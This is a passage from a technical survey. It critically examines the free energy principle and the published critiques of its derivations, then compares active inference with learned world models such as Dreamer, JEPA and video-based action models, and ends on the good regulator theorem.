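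The last step brings in beliefs. Each state of the blanket, b, has a most likely internal state and a distribution over external states, p(η | b). Friston and his co-authors pair the two and define the distribution as the belief that the internal state encodes. The steady-state distribution serves as the generative model. With these definitions, the most likely course of the internal and active states follows the downward slope of variational free energy, and the internal states appear to perceive while the active states appear to act. The belief is the exact posterior by definition, so free energy always equals surprise, whereas an ordinary inference algorithm has to close a gap between the two. The 2022 paper raises the possibility that talk of inference is therefore "just teleological window-dressing". Friston and colleagues answer that, at least over short intervals, the most likely paths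 coincide with those of a Bayesian filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings.

This argument is not specific to life. It is also symmetrical. If the labels for organism and surroundings are swapped, the surroundings infer the state of the organism, so a pond has beliefs about a frog in the same sense that the frog has beliefs about the pond. Friston and colleagues accept this symmetry and ask what distinguishes a person from a candle flame. They suggest that living things are large enough for random fluctuations to average out, which lets them respond to events precisely and predictably. The equations do not establish this conjecture about what living things have in common.

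### Three claims under one name

The argument so far is a mathematical claim about certain random systems. A mistake in the derivation would count against it, and so would a proof that hardly any systems meet its conditions, but a recording from a neuron would not.

Friston's 2010 review, *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?*, also applied the principle to brains, proposing it as a basis for uniting the Bayesian brain hypothesis, neural Darwinism, Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, and optimal control and decision theory. To be more than a redescription, this proposal needs a process theory, which is an account of what neurons actually do. Predictive coding, for example, holds that layers of the brain exchange predictions and errors. Experiments can count against a process theory if the error signals do not appear where it places them, or if a rival predicts behaviour better.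 Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, notes that some researchers think the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories for such tests to work, although he considers active inference falsifiable.

Engineers use the free energy principle as a method for building agents. If another method does the same task better with the same data and computing power, that is evidence against this one. The method could succeed even if brains don't work that way.

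The mathematical claim supports the recipe for building robots less than it seems to. The theorist derives an organism's generative model from its steady state, whereas a robot's designer starts with a generative model and hopes the machine will settle into the steady state that the model describes. Whether a real arm with an imperfect model reaches that state has to be tested.

### Do the derivations hold?

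Friston published a proof of the free energy lemma in *Life as we know it* (2013). Biehl, Pollock and Kanai checked each step of the proof in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) and found that several fail.

One problem was that "Markov blanket" had two definitions. Under one definition, internal and external states do not act on each other directly. Under the other, they are statistically independent in the steady state once the blanket's state is known. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither property implies the other. They constructed a system of four variables (external, sensory, active and internal) in which the internal and external variables never act on each other directly but still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the blanket's state is known. The correlation remains because both variables have interacted with the blanket over time, and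 the blanket's present state does not fully capture that history.

Biehl and colleagues also proved by counterexample that the lemma is false as stated. It requires a belief that depends only on the internal states and makes the free energy equations match the system's actual motion, but for some systems no such belief exists. Even when one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior, so the internal states need not have solved any inference problem. Biehl and colleagues left open whether the general idea could be repaired, and pointed out that their results don't affect agents designed to minimise free energy.

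Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations were correct but that "none confound the FEP". They conceded that early papers had not stated that the principle covers only systems in which the statistical blanket arises from sparse coupling, meaning that no part of the system responds directly to every other part. They also specified that the average internal state for a given blanket state encodes the belief, so the system performs inference only on average rather than at each moment. They compared this to neuroscientists averaging many recordings to find the brain's response to a stimulus.

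Under this second repair, the average internal state depends only on the blanket, so it carries no information about the outside that the blanket lacks. In the vision example, the cortex could hold no information about the object beyond what was on the retina or in the movement of the eye at that moment. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states are what encode the beliefs, and they regard the revised principle as a different proposal from the original.

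In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how many systems meet the free energy principle's conditions. They algebraically derived the steady state of the simplest systems that could qualify, in which every influence is linear and weak, and found that exact Markov blankets are rare. A single blanket variable that acts on both the inside and the outside is generally enough to leave a correlation between them, although the correlation is tiny when the influences are very weak.

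The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the flow, the term with Q, does not cross the blanket. In these systems, that happens only if every influence between the parts has an equal influence in the opposite direction. For the robot at the table, the ball's position affects the camera image, so the image would have to push on the ball just as strongly. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on such asymmetries, for instance to regulate the exchange of matter and energy with their surroundings.

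Aguilera and colleagues also object to what the principle predicts when its conditions do hold. They simulated a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and compared the actual course of the most likely external state with the course that follows the slope of free energy. The second course drifted away in a random walk that the first did not show. The two separated even in the most favourable case, with very little noise and an agent that only observes its environment. The slope describes an average over many possible histories, whereas a system's next move depends on its own history. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do.

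Organisms are neither linear nor weakly coupled to their surroundings, so these results do not rule out that some organisms meet the conditions. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and nonlinear influences to make the conditions harder to meet, but leave that to future work.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They argued that the critics had misread the theory's use of surprise and free energy, but credited them with improving it. Friston and colleagues gave a more substantial answer in their 2022 paper, which changed the mathematics to consider whole histories instead of momentary states. If the inside and the outside never act on each other directly and their fluctuations are independent, then once the starting state and the blanket's entire history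 are known, the history of the inside gives no further information about the outside. This result needs no steady state. It also avoids the four-variable counterexample, because the blanket's whole history includes every earlier moment. Deriving inference from this independence still requires approximations, which hold over short intervals or for things with negligible internal noise. The mathematical claim is now better justified than in 2013, but it is also narrower.

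### What kind of boundary is a Markov blanket?

Even a flawless proof would leave it unclear what a Markov blanket is. Markov blankets began as a tool for statistical models. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables in the model that, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle came to treat this tool as if it were a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "Markov blanket", and the boundary a "Friston blanket".

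A Pearl blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the tabletop robot contains only the balls, the camera image, the joint angles and the robot's computer, the image and the joint angles might form the blanket. If the modeller adds the vibration of the table, the blanket may change, though the robot is the same. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a blanket to show where an agent or a mind ends needs further philosophical premises, even if the mathematics works.

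The technical critiques support this, since they found that a causal interface between two things and a statistical blanket between them are different properties. Friston, Da Costa and Parr explicitly define a thing by its Markov blanket, so "every thing has a Markov blanket" is true by definition. The claim that every cell has one would have to be checked, because biologists already identify cells in other ways.

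### Can anything refute the principle?

Proponents mostly accept that no observation could falsify the free energy principle itself. Friston and colleagues write that it is "not falsifiable as a mathematical statement" and compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. Under that principle, a thrown ball takes the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary, which usually means smallest. They note that this does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. To predict a throw, a physicist also has to supply formulas for the ball's kinetic and potential energy, and if the prediction fails, the error is in those formulas. Someone who applies the free energy principle likewise has to supply a generative model, and that model can be wrong.

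*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis, repeats this defence, including the qualification that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena. For example, measurements could refute a claim that bacteria have a steady state and a blanket of the required kind. The mathematics would still hold, but it would not apply to bacteria. Organisms also grow, age and die, so any steady state they have is approximate and temporary.

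The comparison with least action makes the free energy principle look more constrained than it is. Physicists use the same formula for gravity for every ball and planet, but researchers applying the free energy principle often write a new generative model for each task and have great freedom in choosing it. A simulation of handwriting in the 2022 paper shows how much the model contributes. The simulated agent's model contains a set of points that attract its finger in turn, following equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The simulated arm itself just obeys Newton's laws. As the agent moves to make its predictions come true, it traces shapes that look like the letters j and a. The agent reduces its prediction errors, as the principle requires, but the shapes it draws depend on the model. With a different model, it would have drawn different shapes that fitted the principle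 just as well.

This matters when engineers cite the principle in support of a robot design. If Fujii and Murata's arm had knocked the lid off the table every time, a theorist could have written a generative model under which the arm expects to do exactly that. Since that failure would not have counted against the principle, the arm's success does not count in its favour. Nor does the principle favour one design over another, because if it covers anything that persists behind a suitable blanket, it also covers arms that run on PID control or reinforcement learning. Aguilera and colleagues observe that theories such as active inference "derive a substantial amount of their intellectual and rhetorical support" from the principle. The principle may be a good source of ideas for robot designs, but it is not evidence that the designs work.

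### A count of 819 papers

*A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026), an automated survey from the Active Inference Institute and two other institutions, found a similar divide between the principle and narrower hypotheses. It covers 819 papers, 15.2% on core theory and 64.0% on applications. The survey used a language model to classify whether each abstract supported each of eight hypotheses, with a confidence score and a reason, then combined the results using a formula that weights them by citations.

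Five hypotheses scored above +0.83. They concern the optimality of active inference, predictive coding, the development of bodily form, clinical usefulness and scalability. A hypothesis about language scored just below them, at about +0.83, and the realism of Markov blankets scored about +0.78. The universality of the free energy principle scored lowest, at about +0.48. The largest group of papers was neutral on universality because authors often invoke the principle without testing it, so the low score does not mean that many papers argue against it. Invoking the principle without testing it is what one would expect if it is a mathematical statement.

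The absolute scores deserve little weight because nobody checked the language model's judgements by hand, and abstracts are short and usually favourable accounts of papers. The survey warns that publication bias and the positive tone of academic writing inflate the scores, and considers the rankings more reliable. But the rankings still measure only what researchers write in abstracts. Markov blanket realism scores well, but favourable abstracts don't answer Bruineberg and colleagues' objection that the argument for it lacks a premise.

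## How do learned world models work, and what do they share with active inference?

Some engineers who train world models minimise variational free energy (F), usually under another name. Danijar Hafner and co-workers, who have developed the Dreamer agents since 2018, train them to minimise a number, called the loss, whose formula matches the one for F almost term by term. Dreamer agents differ from active inference agents mostly in how they choose actions. Designs that predict compressed representations or whole videos have less in common with active inference.

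### A state in two parts

The Dreamer line began with PlaNet, an agent that learns from camera images (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). Its model has a state with two parts. The recurrent state h is a list of numbers that a network updates at every step, and the stochastic state z is a random sample from a distribution. A model with only h can predict just one future, and a planner easily exploits the model's mistakes, while a model with only z has trouble remembering things over many steps.

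DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, keeps this design. At step t it computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

and then draws z_t in one of two ways. If there is a new image x_t, an encoder network supplies the distribution q(z_t | h_t, x_t). If there isn't, a dynamics predictor supplies p(z_t | h_t) from the recurrent state alone. Further networks predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues, all from h and z.

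Suppose the robot arm at the table has watched someone drop the red ball into the pot and put the lid on. The latest image shows a closed pot, but h can still hold information from the earlier images, so the model can predict a red patch if the arm lifts the lid. In an imagined rollout no images arrive, so the model uses the dynamics predictor and feeds its own samples back in.

PlaNet chooses actions by searching at every step, using the cross-entropy method. It draws many action sequences from a broad bell curve, predicts where each one leads, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the bell curve to the best sequences and draws again. After a few rounds, it carries out the first action and searches again with the next image. The search never generates images, which makes it fast enough to evaluate thousands of sequences.

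DreamerV3 does its planning in advance. It trains a policy network, the actor, on imagined rollouts of 16 steps that begin from states the agent has actually met. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow each state. For every imagined step the agent computes a return,

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, c_t is zero if the episode has ended, and λ sets how far to rely on the rest of the rollout instead of the critic. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The rollout stops long before that, and the critic has to account for everything later. Training makes an action more probable if its return beat the critic's estimate. When it acts, the agent simply samples from the actor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this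 background planning.

### The Dreamer loss as free energy

For the pot, variational free energy was the divergence of the agent's belief from its prior, minus the average log likelihood of the observation. PlaNet's training objective, with its sign reversed, is the same quantity added up over time:

F = Σ_t ( E[KL[q(s_t | o_≤t, a_<t) || p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]] − E_q[ln p(o_t | s_t)] )

Here o_≤t stands for all the images so far and a_<t for all the earlier actions. The prior is now the model's prediction from the previous state and action, rather than a fixed number such as 0.5. The sum is never less than the surprise of the whole image sequence, given the actions.

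DreamerV3 adjusts this. Writing q for the encoder's distribution and p for the dynamics predictor's, its loss at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) || p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q || sg(p)])

L_pred is the negative of the accuracy term in free energy. The model treats the reward and the continuation flag as two more observations. In practice, the image part is a squared error, which equals, up to a constant, the negative log probability under a bell curve of fixed width.

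L_dyn and L_rep both equal the complexity term. The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds whatever is inside it fixed during training, so L_dyn moves the prediction towards the belief, and L_rep moves the belief towards the prediction. Plain free energy would weight the two equally, but DreamerV3 gives L_rep only a tenth of the weight of L_dyn.

Because of the max, complexity below 1 nat is not penalized. Hafner and colleagues added it because a model can otherwise make its states trivial to predict by leaving out most of what the images contain. Earlier versions needed a different complexity weight for visually rich 3D scenes than for games in which single pixels matter. With these adjustments, one setting worked across more than 150 tasks.

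The adjustments change what the agent believes. In the earlier pot example, the complexity term kept the agent from becoming certain after a red patch. But even certainty has a complexity of only 0.693 nats there, and DreamerV3's loss doesn't penalize complexity below one nat, so only accuracy would count. A model whose whole state was this one yes-or-no variable would learn to treat a red patch as near proof of a ball. The distortion is smaller in a real model, where many variables share the one unpenalized nat, but the encoder's output is still only loosely a Bayesian belief.

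### Reward without curiosity

Active inference agents have preferences where Dreamer has a reward, but it is easy to convert one into the other. If the preference for an outcome is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, then preferences of 0.9 for the blue ball on the dish and 0.1 for anything else correspond to a reward 2.20 higher for success. Preferences of 0.55 and 0.45 correspond to a reward 0.20 higher.

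The information gain matters more. In the earlier one-step comparison, the robot with weak preferences opened the pot only for the information. An agent that maximised the equivalent reward over that step would move the ball in both cases, for an expected reward of 1.54 or 0.14, because opening the pot has an expected reward of zero. Over a longer horizon, Dreamer's actor can learn to open the pot if what it sees there leads to reward later, since the recurrent state retains that information. But it has no incentive to look when no reward depends on what it would see.

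DreamerV3 explores through a small bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. The bonus rewards variety in the actions regardless of what they reveal, so lifting the lid for the tenth time adds as much reward as lifting it for the first.

The reward also affects perception. Because L_pred includes the reward, training favors keeping information in the state that helps predict it, so a model trained to fetch the blue ball may retain little about the red one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) removes this influence during pretraining. The model learns while the agent explores for its own sake, and task rewards train only a separate predictor.

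### Predicting representations

A model that reconstructs images has to account for details such as wood grain and shadows, even when they make no difference to the task. Models built on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) have no decoder, so they don't reconstruct images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings.

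This loss keeps a version of Dreamer's complexity term, because the divergence between two bell curves of the same fixed width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. It drops the accuracy term. On its own, the loss has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the predictor is always right. One remedy is to use the encoder from a pretrained vision network and leave it unchanged, as DINO-WM does. *LeWorldModel* (2026) instead trains everything together with a second loss term that makes the embeddings as a whole follow a bell curve, so they cannot all coincide. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

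A JEPA model usually plans towards a goal image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that was trained first on video and then to predict the effects of a robot's actions. At each step, the cross-entropy method searches for the action sequence whose imagined final embedding is closest to the goal image's embedding. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. The goal image serves as the preferences, much as it does for Fujii and Murata's arm, but the score for each action sequence does not include information gain.

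This planning depends on distances between embeddings reflecting progress on the task, which the prediction loss does not ensure. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that an embedding can encode an object's position accurately even if that position hardly affects the distance. The planner could then prefer a state where the arm is in the right pose but the ball is still in the pan to one where the ball is on the dish but the gripper is slightly off. The paper adds a training term that makes distances between embeddings correlate with distances between true states. This improved planning in manipulation and navigation tasks, but it uses privileged information during training, which is harder to get outside a simulator.

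A standard JEPA predictor also returns a single embedding. If the pot is as likely to be full as empty, one point cannot represent both possibilities. Without a distribution, the model also has no measure of uncertainty from which to compute information gain. *VJEPA* (2026) makes the predictor output a probability distribution, which brings the model closer to a generative model in the active inference sense, though it still does not model the images.

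### Predicting video, and then actions

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the latest Dreamer, which uses a method from video generators and has no recurrent state. A network called a tokenizer first learns to compress video frames and rebuild them, even with parts of the image missing, and then stays fixed. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.

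Its training starts by mixing the true frame x_1 with random noise x_0:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x_0 + τx_1

The network receives the mixture and learns to recover x_1 by minimizing the squared error. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over several passes. The network also learns to take one large step in place of two smaller ones, so Dreamer 4 needs four passes per frame, while a typical diffusion model needs 64 or more. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) applies largely the same method to a model with 350 million parameters.

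The match with free energy is weaker here because the loss contains no divergence between a belief and a prior. The transformer learns to predict representations, which was the purpose of L_dyn, but the tokenizer no longer changes, so there is no counterpart to L_rep that makes the representations easier to predict.

Dreamer 4 chooses actions with a policy and trains in three phases. First, the world model learns from video, some of it without recorded actions. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, and finally improves on them by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, with a penalty that keeps it close to the copied behaviour. The agent never acts in the environment during training.

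*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video generator for robots as a distribution over future frames given the current observation, a sequence of actions and an instruction. Such a generator can rank candidate actions or serve as a simulator for training a policy. Other systems start from the instruction and, according to *Action Images* (2026), typically generate a video of what should happen, then infer which actions would produce it.

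World action models merge the two steps by predicting future video and robot actions together. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) contrasts them with vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to actions. DreamZero, the example in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), builds on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. During training, a single network learns to remove noise added to the video frames and actions together. Given camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, it generates a short stretch of video and the matching movements. After the robot carries out the movements, real images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors don't build up. *Action Images* goes further by drawing the actions themselves as images, so the video generator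 can serve as the policy without extra parts.

DreamZero does no search and has no critic. It generates actions and video in the same sampling process, so the quality of its actions depends on the behaviour in its training data.

### One objective for both traditions

Hafner also worked with Friston on a formula that covers both approaches. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, start with two distributions over an agent's inputs x and its internal variables z. The actual distribution p describes what happens when the agent perceives and acts. The target distribution τ is both its model of the world and its preferences. The agent minimises the divergence of p from τ. If x_< stands for past inputs and x_> for future ones, that divergence is at most, leaving out a constant,

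KL[p(z | x_<) || τ(z)] − E[ln τ(x_< | z)] + KL[p(x_> | x_<, z) || τ(x_> | x_<)] − E[ln τ(z | x) − ln p(z | x_<)]

with each divergence averaged over the inputs. The first two terms are complexity and accuracy for past inputs, in other words variational free energy and the core of Dreamer's loss. The next term pushes future inputs towards preferred ones, and a designer can build the preferences from a reward using exp(r). The last is an information gain. An agent like DreamerV3 minimises the free energy terms, pursues reward and leaves out the information gain. Hafner and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent. An agent that learns representations to inform it about past inputs should also seek out future inputs that inform those representations.

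*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) gives another reason to use the joint divergence. This divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between actual and preferred inputs alone, so reducing it limits how far the agent's inputs can differ from those it prefers.

Active inference agents try to make their inputs as probable as possible under their preferences, whereas this framework's objective has the agent match the distribution of its inputs to those preferences. If the preference for the ball being on the dish is 0.9, a robot that succeeded every time would score 0.105, and one that failed one time in ten would get the best possible score of zero. A designer who wants a reliable robot would therefore have to set the preference close to 1. The objective is close to the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues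 proposed in the same year. It also lets the agent optimise a policy directly, without scoring every possible action sequence. The paper contains no experiments, and instead supports the framework by showing how many existing methods the formula reproduces.

Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues' 2025 agent combines a world model with active inference. It has the usual encoder, transition network and decoder, trained by minimizing variational free energy. Dreamer's actor learns from predicted reward, while theirs learns from the gradient of expected free energy, so it also learns to seek information. They argue that imagining the future step by step is slow and lets errors accumulate, because it requires sampling an action and a state at every step. Predicting the whole horizon at once avoids this but is harder, since the network has to learn how the outcome depends on an entire policy.

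*Human Cognition in Machines* (Rupprecht, Zhao et al., 2026) concludes from a survey that current world models have no motivation beyond hand-crafted rewards, and suggests active inference as a remedy. The best-known agents do lack other motivation, but reinforcement learning can partly supply it without active inference. Hafner and colleagues' 2020 paper lists several existing agents that seek information gain, including Plan2Explore, which explores to improve its world model.

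### What the model is a model of

Hou and colleagues note that robotics researchers use "world model" for latent dynamics models, video predictors and even the implicit predictions inside large policies. They propose that a world model must predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, in a way that helps the robot decide what to do, so generating a plausible video is not enough. The definition is still broad because they count a language instruction as an action. It can therefore include models like DreamZero, which take an instruction but no candidate movement.

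In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the stream of actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. The three can differ enormously in size, even for the same system.

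Their example has a hidden state with two values, such as whether or not the red ball is in the pot. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After either action the agent gets a reading that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.2. Suppose the agent resets the pot, then keeps leaving it alone, and every reading suggests a ball. Its belief that the ball is there rises from 0.8 to 0.94 to 0.985, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Each belief gives a different probability that the next reading will suggest a ball (0.68, 0.76, 0.79). An environment model has to allow for an agent that waits indefinitely, so it needs infinitely many states.

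A simple controller connected to this environment resets the pot, leaves it alone once, leaves it alone a second time if the next reading suggests a ball, and then starts again. Only five situations can arise. The controller may be about to reset the pot, when its belief no longer matters; about to leave it alone for the first time, with a belief of 0.8 or 0.2; or about to leave it alone for the second time, with a belief of 0.94 or 0.5. The joint model needs five states and the agent model needs three. An environment model restricted to this controller's behavior needs six, the same five plus one for any action the controller would not take at that point.

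Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines this restricted environment model. A small state learned from recordings may therefore describe the environment only as one agent meets it. Such a model could predict that agent's future perfectly and still fail to predict the result of a third wait. A world model used for planning has to predict the results of actions that the agent has not taken, and reinforcement learning in imagination changes the policy that produced the data. DreamerV3 handles this by collecting new experience as it trains. Dreamer 4 cannot collect new experience, so its penalty for straying from recorded behaviour matters more.

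PlaNet, Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 take actions as inputs, so under this scheme they are environment models, at least in intent. A vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations is closer to an agent model, and DreamZero is closer to a joint one. The generative model in the free energy principle also resembles a joint model, because it comes from the steady state of an organism and its surroundings as they actually behave. That steady state carries little information about the results of actions the organism never takes. An active inference robot needs this information to compare action sequences, so its designer has to write or train an environment model like Dreamer's.

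## Why are they proposed as foundations for autonomous AI?

Advocates of active inference and of world models want engineers to build autonomous machines around a model that can predict the results of untried actions. Some argue that such a model would save engineering work, and others argue that a capable agent must have one. Predicting these results is hard, and many robots work without such a model. The engineering case for active inference comes largely from position papers without experiments, and the case for necessity rests on theorems whose assumptions a physical robot does not meet.

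### One objective on a small power budget

De Vries thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the current champion humanoid robots at football, even though systems built on language models already rival or exceed human experts at processing documents and writing code. Elite footballers don't use control theory, so he suggests that engineers study how brains process information instead of continuing to refine control and learning algorithms.

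A typical learning robot combines an image network, a planner, a PID controller and a learning algorithm, each with its own software. In de Vries's design, all four become one operation, passing messages between neighbouring parts of a probabilistic model. Suppose the model is a chain of seven quantities, such as the gripper's angle, the lid's position and the ball's position, each with ten possible values. Computing the belief about the last one by brute force means adding up ten million combinations. But each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, so the robot can sum over the first, pass the resulting ten numbers to the second, and continue along the chain, using about 600 multiplications in total.

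A new sensor reading triggers updates only in the part of the model it affects, and the robot can stop updating at any moment and act on its current beliefs. De Vries argues that this suits machines whose deadlines, sensor data, battery charge and surroundings keep changing. For example, a drone that tracks more and more targets has less computing power for each one, and should become gradually less accurate instead of failing.

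The paper reports no robot experiments or benchmark comparisons, and it describes a team of active inference footballers only in outline. De Vries calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated" because researchers have shown the claimed benefits only in small-scale experiments. He adds that the most mature open-source software for the method is not yet ready for production use.

Message passing saves computation when connections are sparse, so experiments would have to test whether it still does so with camera images, which are harder to divide up because thousands of pixels all depend on the light and the arm's position. They would also have to test whether a robot that stops computing early has a good enough belief to act on. A trained policy like Dreamer's needs only a small, fixed amount of computation per action, so any advantage of message passing would have to appear when the available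 computing power changes. Current football robots play poorly, which is evidence that existing methods fall short, but not that active inference would do better.

### Replacing the reward

De Vries also objects that a person has to design the reward function in reinforcement learning, and that it is notoriously difficult to find one that works in all the conditions a robot meets. *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) extends this objection to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal that AI agents should learn from their own experience as high-quality human data runs out. Wen argues that people would then spend their time writing and adjusting rewards instead of preparing data. Wen calls the inability of current systems to form and revise their own objectives the "grounded-agency gap". In Wen's proposal, an agent would minimise expected free energy, which would give it its own motivation to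 explore and pursue goals. A large language model would serve as its generative model, proposing possible states of the world, candidate actions and their likely results.

In Wen's example, a robot laboratory assistant is preparing an enzyme test when the indicator unexpectedly turns yellow, a sign of acid. A robot rewarded for finishing efficiently might pour in concentrated base and splash it. An active inference robot compares the expected free energy of four options: 0.2 for measuring the acidity and then adding base carefully, 0.4 for asking a person, 0.6 for adding base at once and 0.8 for starting again. It chooses the lowest, so it measures first. Nobody has built this robot, and the numbers are illustrative. Applying the paper's formula to its own figures for information gain and preferences would give the first option −1.85 instead of 0.2, but the ranking would be the same.

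The comparison is also uneven. Wen gives the active inference robot five handwritten preferences, the strongest of which, with a weight of 0.95, is that no corrosive liquid should touch the bench or the researcher. The reward-driven robot is only instructed to be efficient. If a designer converted the five preferences into rewards, that robot would also have a reason not to splash, and only the information gain would still distinguish the two. Writing preferences in plain language may be easier than tuning numbers, but a person still has to specify them.

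Wen acknowledges that combinations of active inference and reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on very large problems such as Go. Wen also argues that minimising free energy would save electricity, but leaves the measurements to future work.

### Friston and LeCun at Davos

Yann LeCun also argues for world models by pointing to what current systems lack. In a World Economic Forum podcast from the 2024 Davos meeting, he predicted systems that will be able to remember and "will understand the physical world, which is not the case for current systems". A language model generates text one piece at a time, based on what is likely to come next. LeCun favours machines that predict the outcomes of several courses of action and choose the one that ends closest to a goal, as V-JEPA 2 does. A language model can also write out several plans and compare them, so the contrast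 isn't absolute. His argument is stronger for physical skills, because text contains little about details such as how hard to squeeze a lid.

Friston and LeCun discussed their views on a Financial Times panel at the same meeting. HackerNoon's *Deep Learning is Rubbish* takes its title from Friston's verdict and quotes LeCun's prediction that "the future of AI is non-generative". *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (Maier, 2025) reports that they agreed AI systems lacked key elements of living intelligence in perception, memory, reasoning and action. LeCun argued that deep learning is the only known way to train systems, while Friston advocated an alternative based on the free energy principle.

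Maier also reports that both men consider the principle the most energy-efficient form of learning. This is weak evidence that LeCun endorses it, because Maier advocates active inference and LeCun's next remark is "we don't know how to do this today with AI systems".

Active inference robots usually model the camera images themselves, whereas LeCun's JEPA models do not. Both approaches can use deep networks, as Fujii and Murata's active inference arm does.

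World models have larger backers than the free energy principle, including LeCun's startup AMI and Google DeepMind, which develops the Dreamer agents. Fortune (2026) reported in January that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) also names Fei-Fei Li, who emphasises spatial understanding, and Yoshua Bengio, who emphasises causality and reasoning.

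Active inference has a smaller base of support. At Davos, Friston represented the company VERSES AI. De Vries's group at Eindhoven works with the company Lazy Dynamics, and GN Advanced Science helped fund his paper. The Active Inference Institute and university groups such as the one at Keio also work on the theory. Wen, who wrote a position paper on the approach, works at IBM, but the paper does not mean the company backs it.

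### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offered a proof that every competent agent has a model. Such a proof would make the engineering comparisons less important. The paper comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and its examples of regulators include an airport control tower and a hunter shooting at a pheasant. In the paper's setup, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of z is as low as possible, meaning that the outcome varies as little as it can.

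In the proof, if a regulator used two responses to the same system event s that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards one of them would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore give the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a function h that assigns one response to each system event. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model of the system, and conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator.

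Suppose the robot arm has to lift a pot that may be full or empty, and a firm grip works for both. An arm that always grips firmly never drops the pot, and its function h gives the same response to both. By the theorem's definition, this arm is a model of the pot, although it carries no information about what is inside. An arm that switches at random between a firm and a very firm grip does just as well but is not a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex". An arm that always drops the pot also has an outcome entropy of zero, so it counts as successful.

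*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the theorem defines a model too loosely to provide evidence that agents need one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace the good regulator theorem with one that uses a different notion of model. In their setup, an agent and its environment change together in discrete, deterministic steps, and an observer specifies which of their combined states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside it. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates in response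 to its sensors.

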